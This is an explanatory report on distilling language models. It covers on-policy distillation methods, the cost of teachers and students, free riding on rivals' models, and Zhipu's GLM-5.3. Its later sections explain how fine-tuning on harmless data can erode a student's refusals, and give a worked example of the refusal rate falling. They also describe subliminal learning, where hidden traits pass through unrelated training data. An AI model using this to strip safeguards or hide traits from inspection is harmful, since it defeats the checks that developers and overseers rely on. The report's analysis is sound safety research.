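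Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a more flexible method called GKD, for generalised knowledge distillation. It separates the question of who writes the training text from the question of how to compare the two models' probabilities. If D is the chosen measure of difference, the loss is

L = (1 − λ) D(on fixed text) + λ D(on the student's text).

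In GKD, λ sets the share of training text that the student writes, from none at 0 to all at 1. With λ = 0 and forward KL, GKD is the same as the older kind of distillation. GKD treats each piece of text as given and compares the two models' predictions at every position. Unlike MiniLLM, it ignores how an early word affects later ones, which makes training simpler and more stable.

The researchers used a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Training on student-written text improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did in summarising, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The smallest student summarised better when trained this way on 5% of the articles, with no human-written summaries, than when trained by fixed-text distillation on all the articles and summaries.

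These experiments support training on the student's own text more strongly than they support any particular measure of the difference between student and teacher. Reverse KL was clearly better for following varied instructions, forward KL also worked well in arithmetic, and blends of the two did best in translation. Agarwal and colleagues started from students that could already write adequate responses, because a teacher can't usefully correct text that is mostly nonsense.

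### When the scores don't help

A negative score makes the chosen token less likely, but it doesn't identify a better one. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token it chose, 0.4 to another wrong token and 0.001 to the token the teacher prefers. According to Song and Zheng, the update raises the logit of every unchosen token in proportion to its current probability. It therefore raises the other wrong token's logit 400 times as much as the right one's. The right token would get a large positive score if the student chose it, but the student would do so only about once in a thousand attempts.

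Scoring only the chosen token is still the most common approach, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026). The alternative is to compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, or for the few dozen most likely. This shows the student which tokens to make more or less likely, but takes far more memory for long responses. It also helps to start with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab explains that this lets the student produce new words and methods, which reverse KL can then select among.

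The scores can also be misleading. A teacher estimates which token is likely to come next, and after a mistake that isn't always the token that leads to a correct answer. If the student has written that 41 ÷ 6 is about 7.8, the teacher may give a high probability to rounding up to 8, which follows from the line before, and a low one to "wait", which could start a correction. In one study that Song and Zheng describe, a teacher became less accurate at finishing mathematics solutions as the student-written part grew longer. In another, which used images, leaving more of the student's mistaken reasoning in place shifted the teacher's preference from the right answer towards the student's wrong one.

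DAgger's guarantee depends on the same condition. A teacher that can't recover from a student's mistakes can teach the student little about correcting them, however well it solves problems by itself. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) likewise reports that the teacher's supervision gets less reliable later in a student's response.

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can lower it only by behaving in ways to which the teacher assigns high probability. But the useless, repetitive text in the MiniLLM experiments also met that condition, because another repetition is easy to predict once a phrase has appeared several times. The claim therefore holds only where the teacher assigns low probability to bad text.

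Training can also fail partway. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned logic puzzles from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. With standard on-policy distillation, the student's performance improved at first, then collapsed, and even after recovering it stayed below the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training.

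One repair researchers have tried is to train the teacher to continue from students' unfinished work. Another, which Song and Zheng describe, is to test whether the teacher can solve each problem and use ordinary reinforcement learning where it can't. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) adds some training on the teacher's own solutions, selected for being correct and for fitting the student. In effect, this restores part of the fixed-text training that on-policy distillation was meant to replace.

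### Grades, preferences and critiques

Even when a teacher model's probabilities are unavailable, it can still grade the student's answers with written comments or scores. Grading requests attributed to DeepSeek are now part of the dispute over unauthorised distillation.

The teacher might grade each response against a rubric, a list of things a good response should do. Suppose four attempts at the same prompt get 8, 6, 6 and 4 points out of ten. The formula DeepSeek used to train R1 converts these grades into advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in the best attempt then gets +1.4, even those in a mistaken sentence, whereas a teacher's probabilities would score each token separately. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a grade supplies a roughly fixed amount of information per response, while token scores supply an amount that grows with the response's length.

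Song and Zheng describe a method that compares the teacher's response to a prompt with the student's, turns the differences into a rubric for that prompt, and rewards the student for meeting its criteria. The criteria can therefore target this particular student's mistakes.

Preference labels need even less from the teacher, which only has to choose the better of two responses. A developer can use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how good a response is, and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Another approach trains a model to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and rewards the student when that model classifies its response as the teacher's. The model has to keep learning as the student improves.

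A stand-in teacher can also turn a written critique into token scores, as in EvoOPD. Another method uses a frozen copy of the student as the stand-in. Adding the critique to the copy's input changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and the student is trained to match those new probabilities without the critique in its own input.

The grader doesn't have to be stronger than the student, especially when it has a reference answer, because checking an answer against a known one is usually easier than coming up with one. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers used an older 72-billion-parameter model to score responses against reference answers while training their flagship models, the largest of which had 235 billion parameters. For questions without a reference answer, they used a reward model trained on people's preferences.

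Agarwal and colleagues combined a reward with token scores. Their student summarised news articles, and a separate model rewarded it for statements that the article supported. The objective was

(1 − α) × reward − α × D(on the student's text),

where α sets the weight of distillation. A higher α brought the summaries closer to human-written ones, while a lower α made them more faithful to the article. With both signals, the student's summaries were more factually consistent than those of a teacher 12 times its size. A teacher also makes things up, so copying it perfectly wouldn't have achieved this.

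### Gains and costs compared with fixed traces

The Qwen3 researchers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already been trained on fixed responses from larger models. Both methods used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Additional GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
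| Fixed responses only | 55.0 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. As in DeepSeek's comparison, this figure leaves out the GPU-hours used to train the teacher. The researchers also measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, this share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and stayed the same with reinforcement learning. They took this as a sign that the teacher had extended what the student could do, but the test has only 30 problems, so the rise represents one additional problem solved.

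This comparison doesn't show whether more fixed traces would have worked as well. Thinking Machines Lab examined that question with a similar 8-billion-parameter student, which scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 fixed traces. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated from the trend in earlier training that reaching 70% would otherwise take about 2 million fixed traces.

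On that estimate, on-policy distillation took about a ninth of the computation of fixed-trace training if the traces already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them. The lab never ran the larger fixed-trace training, so both ratios assume that the trend would have continued. They may also hold only for this stage of training. The student had already made most of its gains from the first 400,000 traces, and the lab found that later gains from fixed traces take much more computation than early ones.

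The savings come partly from having the smaller model generate the text, which is slow, while the larger one only reads it. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one training step with a 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds. Replacing that teacher with three models, one of them twice as large, raised the time to only 1,043 seconds, because most of it was spent generating the student's text. Fixed traces, however, can be collected once and reused for many students, whereas on-policy distillation needs new text and a running teacher each time.

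The teacher can be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The lab then trained the new model further, using the original Qwen3-8B to score its responses to general prompts. Its instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and its score on company questions rose to 41%.

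### Use in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4

Alibaba used both kinds of distillation to train the six smaller Qwen3 models, five with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each student first trained on fixed responses from larger models, some with long reasoning and some without. It then generated its own responses, and training moved its probabilities towards those of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. This process replaced the four-stage training used for the flagship models and took about a tenth of the GPU-hours.

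DeepSeek instead used on-policy distillation to combine several models' skills in one. It first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). More than ten of these then served as teachers for a single student. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the student to the specialists, and the student learns mainly from the specialist relevant to the task. This replaced a stage in the training of DeepSeek's previous model that applied reinforcement learning to many kinds of task at once. DeepSeek says the change avoids the loss of ability that often follows such mixed training.

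The company compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because scoring only the chosen token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would have taken too much memory, so the system saved the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities when needed.

DeepSeek-V4's training also used rubrics to grade tasks whose results software can't easily check. The model graded its own answers, and reinforcement learning improved both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek reports that this made the scores more robust and required few human labels, though a model that grades its own work may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

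Other developers have adopted similar methods. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the models that combine specialists or choose between teachers by subject. MiMo-V2-Flash's training can add rewards for correct results to the teachers' token scores, so the student isn't limited to what its teachers would have written.

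## What a distilled model costs to make and to run

Developers usually leave out the cost of the teacher when they report savings from distillation, as Alibaba did for Qwen3. The full cost of a distilled model has four parts: training the teacher, pretraining the student's base model, buying and filtering the teacher's outputs, and fine-tuning the student on them. Different organisations often pay for different parts, so a university group can truthfully report making a reasoning model for less than the price of a laptop, even though the models it started from cost far more.

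### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter student on 100,000 reasoning traces averaging 8,000 tokens each, or 800 million tokens in total. If the teacher's API costs $10 per million output tokens, generating the traces costs $8,000.

A rule of thumb gives the cost of fine-tuning. To process one token, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly

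C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. With three passes through the traces, D is 2.4 billion, and C comes to about 1.15 × 10²⁰. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 80 hours for this, which costs $200 at $2.50 an hour.

The same rule applies to pretraining. Assume that both the teacher and the student's base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, and that the teacher has 400 billion active parameters. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count here.)

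| Cost | GPU-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the teacher | 25 million | 62.5 million |
| Pretraining the student's base model | 500,000 | 1.25 million |
| Buying the teacher's outputs | – | 8,000 |
| Fine-tuning the student | 80 | 200 |

If the base model is free to download, the developer pays only the last two costs in the table, which total $8,200. That is less than 1% of the cost of pretraining the base model and about 0.01% of the cost of pretraining the teacher. The teacher's full cost would be higher, because the table leaves out its reinforcement learning, failed experiments and staff.

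The teacher's outputs cost 40 times as much as the fine-tuning, so a larger student adds little to the total. Fine-tuning one with 32 billion parameters would cost $800. Filtering matters more, because if half the traces contain wrong answers, the developer has to buy 200,000 to keep 100,000, and the price doubles to $16,000. A company that owns the teacher pays only for the computation. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so 800 million tokens would take about 440 GPU-hours, or $1,100, if the GPUs ran as efficiently as they do in training. GPUs usually run less efficiently when generating text, so the real cost would be higher.

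### What the famous low figures leave out

Four well-known student models each reportedly cost less than $1,000. None of the figures includes pretraining, and three cover only the final fine-tuning.

| Student | Reported cost | What the figure covers | What it leaves out, besides the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Under $600 | Teacher's outputs and fine-tuning | LLaMA's pretraining |
| Vicuna 13B | About $300 | Fine-tuning | LLaMA's pretraining; 70,000 conversations |
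| Sky-T1 32B | Under $450 | Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5's training; generating and rewriting 17,000 records |
| s1 32B | A few tens of dollars | Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5's training; generating and filtering 59,000 traces |

The most complete cost figures are for Alpaca. Taori and colleagues paid OpenAI just under $500 for 52,000 instructions and responses, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. These figures exclude the pretraining of Alpaca's base model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Meta used 82,000 GPU-hours for that, according to LMSYS, which is more than 3,000 times as many as the fine-tuning took. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, thought much of its performance came from LLaMA and called the base model "still a key bottleneck" in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

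LMSYS, which developed Vicuna, paid nothing for the ShareGPT conversations. It also saved money by training on spot instances, spare cloud computers that the provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice. Fine-tuning would have cost about $1,000 without spot instances.

The next two students learned from long reasoning traces. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that a Berkeley team fine-tuned in 19 hours on eight GPUs, for about $450. The team had first generated solutions with QwQ, thrown out the incorrect ones, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest in a consistent format. The $450 covers the successful training run but not the team's failed experiments. Adding programming problems to an early version of the data lowered the student's AIME 2024 score from 43.3% to 36.7%, and the team had to find a better mixture. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters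 improved only modestly and often produced repetitive text.

The lowest figure is for s1, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. That is about seven GPU-hours, or $17 at the example's rate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the cost as "a few tens of dollars". The training set had only 1,000 traces, but the researchers chose them from 59,000 that a Gemini model had written. To find difficult questions, they had two Qwen models attempt about 50,000 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the attempts. At the example's price and length, all 59,000 traces would cost about $4,700, and the 1,000 they kept would cost $80.

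Filtering the traces improved the student's results. A student trained on 1,000 traces picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the carefully chosen set. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. The success of the $17 run therefore depended mostly on work done before it started. The researchers' starting model, Qwen, could also already solve 84% of the MATH-500 problems. They suspected that it had learned to reason in pretraining and that their traces only activated the ability.

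These prices are accurate for a developer who can get everything else free, as many now can. The training data for Sky-T1 and s1 is public, so anyone can repeat the fine-tuning without paying for a teacher model's output. But the prices don't include the cost of creating such an ability when no teacher model has it yet.

### What the student costs to run

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. The student in the example therefore does 16 billion operations per token, and its teacher does 800 billion, or 50 times as many. API prices span a similar range. The table gives the price of a million output tokens, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, and, for OpenAI's models, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

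| Company | Expensive model | Mid-priced model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, $40 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, $10 | Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol, $10 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, $20 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, $7.50 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, $3.75 |

Input tokens cost a fifth as much in every case. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash in January 2027, and Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku on prompts longer than 100,000 tokens. At these prices, the example's 800 million tokens would cost $32,000 from Fable or Astra. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for their results, which would cut the Fable bill to $16,000.

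Companies don't always disclose which of their cheap models they distilled from larger ones. Alibaba disclosed it for the smaller Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek for the models it distilled from R1. Not all cheap models are distilled, and prices also fall for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI halved the price of Sol and cut Luna's by slightly more, crediting improvements in inference (running a trained model) and in caching, which avoids processing the same input twice.

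Models priced at $0.50 per million tokens, such as Haiku and Luna, weaken the case for making one's own. Suppose the example's student costs a fiftieth of its teacher's price to run, or $0.20 per million tokens. It would repay its $8,200 cost after about 840 million tokens if it replaced the teacher at $10 per million, but only after about 27 billion if it replaced Haiku or Luna.

Even that assumes the student is always busy. A developer who rents a GPU continuously at $2.50 an hour pays $1,800 a month whether or not anyone uses it. The same money buys 180 million output tokens at $10 per million, or 3.6 billion at $0.50. To match the lower price, the student would have to generate about 1,400 tokens per second around the clock. For a developer with less traffic, a private student makes sense mainly if it does a particular job better than the cheap public models, or if the data can't be sent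 to an outside model provider.

### When the small model is cheaper per finished task

A price per token doesn't include the cost of failure. If one attempt costs c, checking the result costs v, and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a correct result is

(c + v) / p,

provided that a model can keep trying and that each attempt has the same chance. Take an invented task that needs 10,000 output tokens, with a small model priced at $0.50 per million and a large one at $40.

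| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.005 | $0.40 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 95% |
| Cost per correct result, if checking is free | $0.01 | $0.42 |
| Cost per correct result, if each check costs $1 | $2.51 | $1.47 |

When software can check the result, as it can for many mathematics and programming problems, the small model costs much less overall, even though it fails more than half the time. When a person has to check, the large model costs less because that person spends less time checking wrong answers. The two cost the same when a check costs about 28 cents, or 34 seconds of work at $30 an hour.

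DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion parameters has a success rate of 72.6% on AIME 2024, and the one with 1.5 billion has a success rate of 28.9%. If their responses are equally long, the larger model does about 21 times as much computation per attempt but succeeds only 2.5 times as often, so it uses about eight times as much computation per correct answer.

That calculation overestimates the small model, though, because attempts at the same problem aren't independent. A student model that solves 29% of problems on average may solve some every time and others never. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, but its accuracy still fell short of s1's. A checker could pick out a rare correct answer that voting would miss, but it can't help with a problem the model never solves.

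One solution is to try the small model first and pass its failures to the large one. In the invented example, if the small model never solves 60% of the tasks and checking is free, this costs about $0.26 per task, well above one cent but well below the $0.42 for using the large model throughout.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use. Google charges the same rate for reasoning tokens as for the response, so a small model that reasons for longer can lose its price advantage. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had both models draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several levels of reasoning effort. At "high" effort, the drawing cost 2.41 cents with Sol and 11.55 cents with the larger Astra, but at Sol's maximum effort it cost 13.69 cents. Judging by their prices, Sol generated nearly five times as many tokens at maximum as Astra did at "high". There was only one drawing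 per setting, so the test shows that the smaller model can cost more, but not how often it does.

Benchmarks with many tasks confirm that token prices are a poor guide to what a model costs to run. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found this difference on the same benchmark, though the two models have identical token prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are 20% cheaper than its predecessor's, but OpenAI says it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost. Most of that saving must have come from something other than the price cut. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks.

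None of these tests compares a distilled student with its own teacher with retries and checking included, so a developer still has to make that comparison on the job in question. The companies' advice follows the same logic as the formula. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks such as classifying or extracting text, where failures are few and easy to spot, and OpenAI describes Luna similarly. Large and small models can also share a job. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic presents Fable as suitable for advising smaller models or delegating work to them. Artificial Analysis put Fable's average cost at $26.54 per task on its index, so giving the easier steps to smaller models can save a lot of money.

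### Free riding

The gap between $62.5 million and $8,200 could also make future teachers harder to fund. A company that builds a teacher has to recover the money from its customers. If rivals can copy the teacher's abilities cheaply and charge less, the company earns less from it and has less reason to build another. Economists call this free riding, because the rivals benefit from an investment they didn't pay for.

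Soon after Alpaca appeared, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* that even paid access to a model lets competitors "nearly-clone" it without the work of building a fine-tuning dataset. In a 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party apply this argument to national competition. The foreword contrasts American companies, which invest billions, with Chinese developers, who harvest those companies' outputs and sell at prices the American companies struggle to match.

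Copiers pay for the outputs they buy, but not nearly enough to fund a teacher model. In the worked example, the teacher's owner would need about 7,800 customers spending $8,000 each to recover its pretraining costs, even if answering their questions cost nothing. The same outputs can also train many students. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

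One reply is that copying takes time, and the owner can charge more until a copy appears. Suppose the teacher model in the example earns $10 million a month after running costs while it has no equal, and $2 million a month once it does. With no copies, it would recover its $62.5 million in just over six months. If a copy appears after six months, it would take about seven months to recover that sum. If a copy appears after three months, it would take about 19, and a newer model may well have replaced the teacher by then. The damage therefore depends much more on how long the lead lasts than on the price of the copy.

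How far a distilled model trails the original depends on which capabilities its developer wants to copy. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, and cites a warning from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that relying on it leaves developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But a distilled model can come very close on a single skill. With extra reasoning time, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while the Gemini model it was distilled from scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem. The two House committees also argue that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity, though copying is only one possible reason.

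A second reply, from Gudibande and colleagues in 2023, is that copiers still need a strong base model. This need protects the owner of a leading general model more than the owner of a narrow skill. A rival that wants to match everything the teacher can do will probably need a student of similar size. In the example, pretraining one would cost another $62.5 million, and copying would save only some of the later training. A rival that only wants a small specialised student can download a base model for free, as the developers of Sky-T1 and s1 did.

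Others point out that copying lowers prices, which hurts the teacher's owner but benefits everyone who uses AI. The owner can compete by distilling the teacher itself. It has advantages over outsiders because it can read all of the teacher's probabilities and reasoning and pays no API price. American companies already compete at the cheap end of the market. In September 2026, Franzen listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at $0.60 outside peak hours.

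It's hard to say how much of the fall in prices is due to copying. OpenAI has given engineering reasons for its price cuts, and the House committees attribute the low prices of Chinese models partly to state funding, subsidised computing power and a willingness to run at a loss. Lower prices would harm users in the long run only if they stopped companies from building teacher models that would have been worth the cost. That hasn't obviously happened, since the committees describe American companies as racing to build more powerful models. Those companies might have invested even more if nobody could copy them, but that can't be observed directly.

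## Whether safeguards and hidden traits pass to the student

A cheap copy of a model may lack the original's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic uses this as a main argument against unauthorised distillation, saying the resulting models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but gives no measurements to support it. Whether the claim is right depends on which safeguards are meant and what the student's training text contains.

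### Why abilities can pass without refusals

Some safeguards are outside the model. A company that sells access through an API can screen requests, monitor how customers use the model and close accounts. A student can't learn these measures from the teacher's text. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, a developer collecting responses gets only an error message.

Refusals are different because the teacher model writes them, so a student can learn to imitate them like any other response if the training text includes some. A developer who wants a student that can program will mostly send the teacher ordinary programming problems, which it has no reason to refuse. Nothing in the fine-tuning loss then rewards the student for refusing a request for malware. Filtering can also remove the few refusals in the data. DeepSeek, for example, kept R1's mathematics and programming solutions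 only if they reached the right answer, and a refusal would fail that check.

A student model can learn to do harm from harmless examples. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to exploit it, so a student trained on thousands of bug reports may be able to find flaws for an attacker, even though none of its training text concerned attacks.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals that the student already had. The same parameters produce its responses to every request, so training on one kind of request can change how it responds to others. Refusals are easy to disturb because they often depend on the first few words. Suppose a chat model begins 90% of its responses to a dangerous request with "I can't" and the other 10% with words that lead into an answer. A developer then trains it on reasoning traces that all begin "Okay, let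 me work through this". If this makes the odds of answering 20 times higher for every request, they go from 1:9 to 20:9, and the refusal rate falls from 90% to 31%. (These numbers are invented, and the effect would usually be smaller on requests unlike the training examples. A reasoning model can also decide to refuse after it has started working.)

The obvious remedy is to mix refusals into the training text. At the earlier example's price of $10 per million tokens, 2,000 refusals of 200 tokens each would add $4 to a bill of $8,000. The developer would also have to collect dangerous requests, along with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so that the student doesn't learn to refuse both. That takes some care, but a developer that can run a large distillation project can manage it, so if its student has no safeguards, the more likely reason is that the developer didn't make them a priority.

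### Testing the claim

A student model that refuses less often than its teacher hasn't necessarily lost any safeguards. The two hypothetical students below have the same teacher and end up with the same refusal rate on dangerous requests.

| Student's starting point | Teacher | Student before distillation | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Chat model with safety training | 95% | 80% | 40% |

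Distillation gave the first student most of its refusals and removed half of the second student's. Both fell 55 points short of the teacher, so a comparison with the teacher alone would not show this difference. A fair test therefore has to include the model the student started from. It should also include ordinary requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

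One early comparison of this kind goes against Anthropic's claim. In the False Promise study, Gudibande and colleagues gave their students prompts designed to draw out offensive text. The more ChatGPT text the students trained on, the less toxic their responses became, because they had learned to refuse as ChatGPT did. Their training text included ShareGPT conversations, and users sometimes ask for things a chatbot refuses. These students learned style best, and refusing is partly a matter of style.

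Developers can also pass on safety behaviour deliberately, as Microsoft did for Phi-4-reasoning with prompt erasing. The student repeated versions of the erased safety guidelines, so it had clearly learned them from the teacher's responses alone. This doesn't show how well the student would resist someone trying to get around the guidelines. A student could learn to refuse a plainly worded harmful request and still comply when the same request is disguised.

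Anthropic says that in one campaign, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" responses to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to help teach the restrictions it wanted, in addition to leaving others behind.

Anthropic's claim is therefore too broad for distillation in general, but more plausible for the campaigns it was describing. These mostly targeted programming, tool use and agentic reasoning, and such text would contain few refusals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the point more carefully, saying that illicit distillation lets developers copy leading capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". This puts the responsibility on the developer, which could add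 its own safeguards but may not.

### Subliminal learning

A developer can search training text for refusals, but some traits can pass to a student through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers gave the teacher a trait, for instance by telling it "You are obsessed with cats", and had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of the number sequence "845, 778, 982". After they fine-tuned a student on the numbers, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

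Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later reported it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. A preference for cats is harmless, but a more serious trait might spread in the same way. A developer who read the training text or searched it for keywords would find nothing to remove.

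A short calculation shows how this is possible when student and teacher start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ in its parameters. For any input, let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each of the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the square of this difference, its first step changes its parameters by

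δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, and here it is

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's change was the most direct way to strengthen the trait, a small enough step by the student will also strengthen the trait in the student or leave it unchanged. The same holds when the student trains with KL divergence and, on average, when it trains on text sampled from the teacher.

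A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its score for writing a certain number is a + 2b, its score for choosing cats is a, and both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to choose cats raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. Each student then trains only until its number score matches the teacher's.

| Model | a | b | Number score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
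| Teacher | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Student with the same starting model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Same, but training can change only a | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Student whose number score is 2b − a | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The first student acquires a fifth of the teacher's preference for cats without training on anything about cats. The last student has a different internal connection between numbers and cats, so training on the same numbers slightly reduces its preference for cats. The mathematics gives no reason to expect a trait to pass reliably between models with different starting parameters.

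The calculation covers only one small step, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be too small to notice. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights. Telling a teacher to love cats doesn't change its weights, so the calculation applies in that case only if the instruction affects the teacher's outputs much as a small change in weights would.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The third row of the toy table suggests one way the training method could matter. When training can change only a few things, the student has fewer ways to match the numbers, and the only one available may also carry the trait. If the effect depends on LoRA, developers who update all of a student's weights have less to worry about. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service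 works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Subliminal learning is probably a bigger concern for a company that distils its own models than for one that copies a rival's, because a company's own teacher and student often share a base model. A company copying a rival's model would normally start from its own base model instead. Searching the training text can miss the trait, so a company distilling its own models would need to test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using it and test the student afterwards.

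### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

These distinctions are hard to apply to a real product such as GLM-5.3, an open-weight model announced in August 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. American companies and agencies accuse Zhipu of unauthorised distillation, and Anthropic says that GLM-5.3 has no meaningful safeguards. However, the public evidence doesn't establish that Zhipu copied the hacking ability without the safeguards.

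Anthropic named Zhipu in September 2026 as one of seven Chinese developers that had distilled Claude without permission. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists agentic reasoning, tool use, programming and data analysis among the abilities taken, though it describes the group as a whole, not Zhipu specifically. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that developers including Zhipu used networks of fraudulent accounts to extract its models' reasoning.

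The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make a similar accusation in a joint advisory from September 2026. The advisory's summary links DeepSeek's distillation to the R1 and V3 models and Alibaba's to the Qwen family. It also accuses Zhipu of malicious distillation of American models, but gives no further detail.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. The security company Graphistry said the model might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

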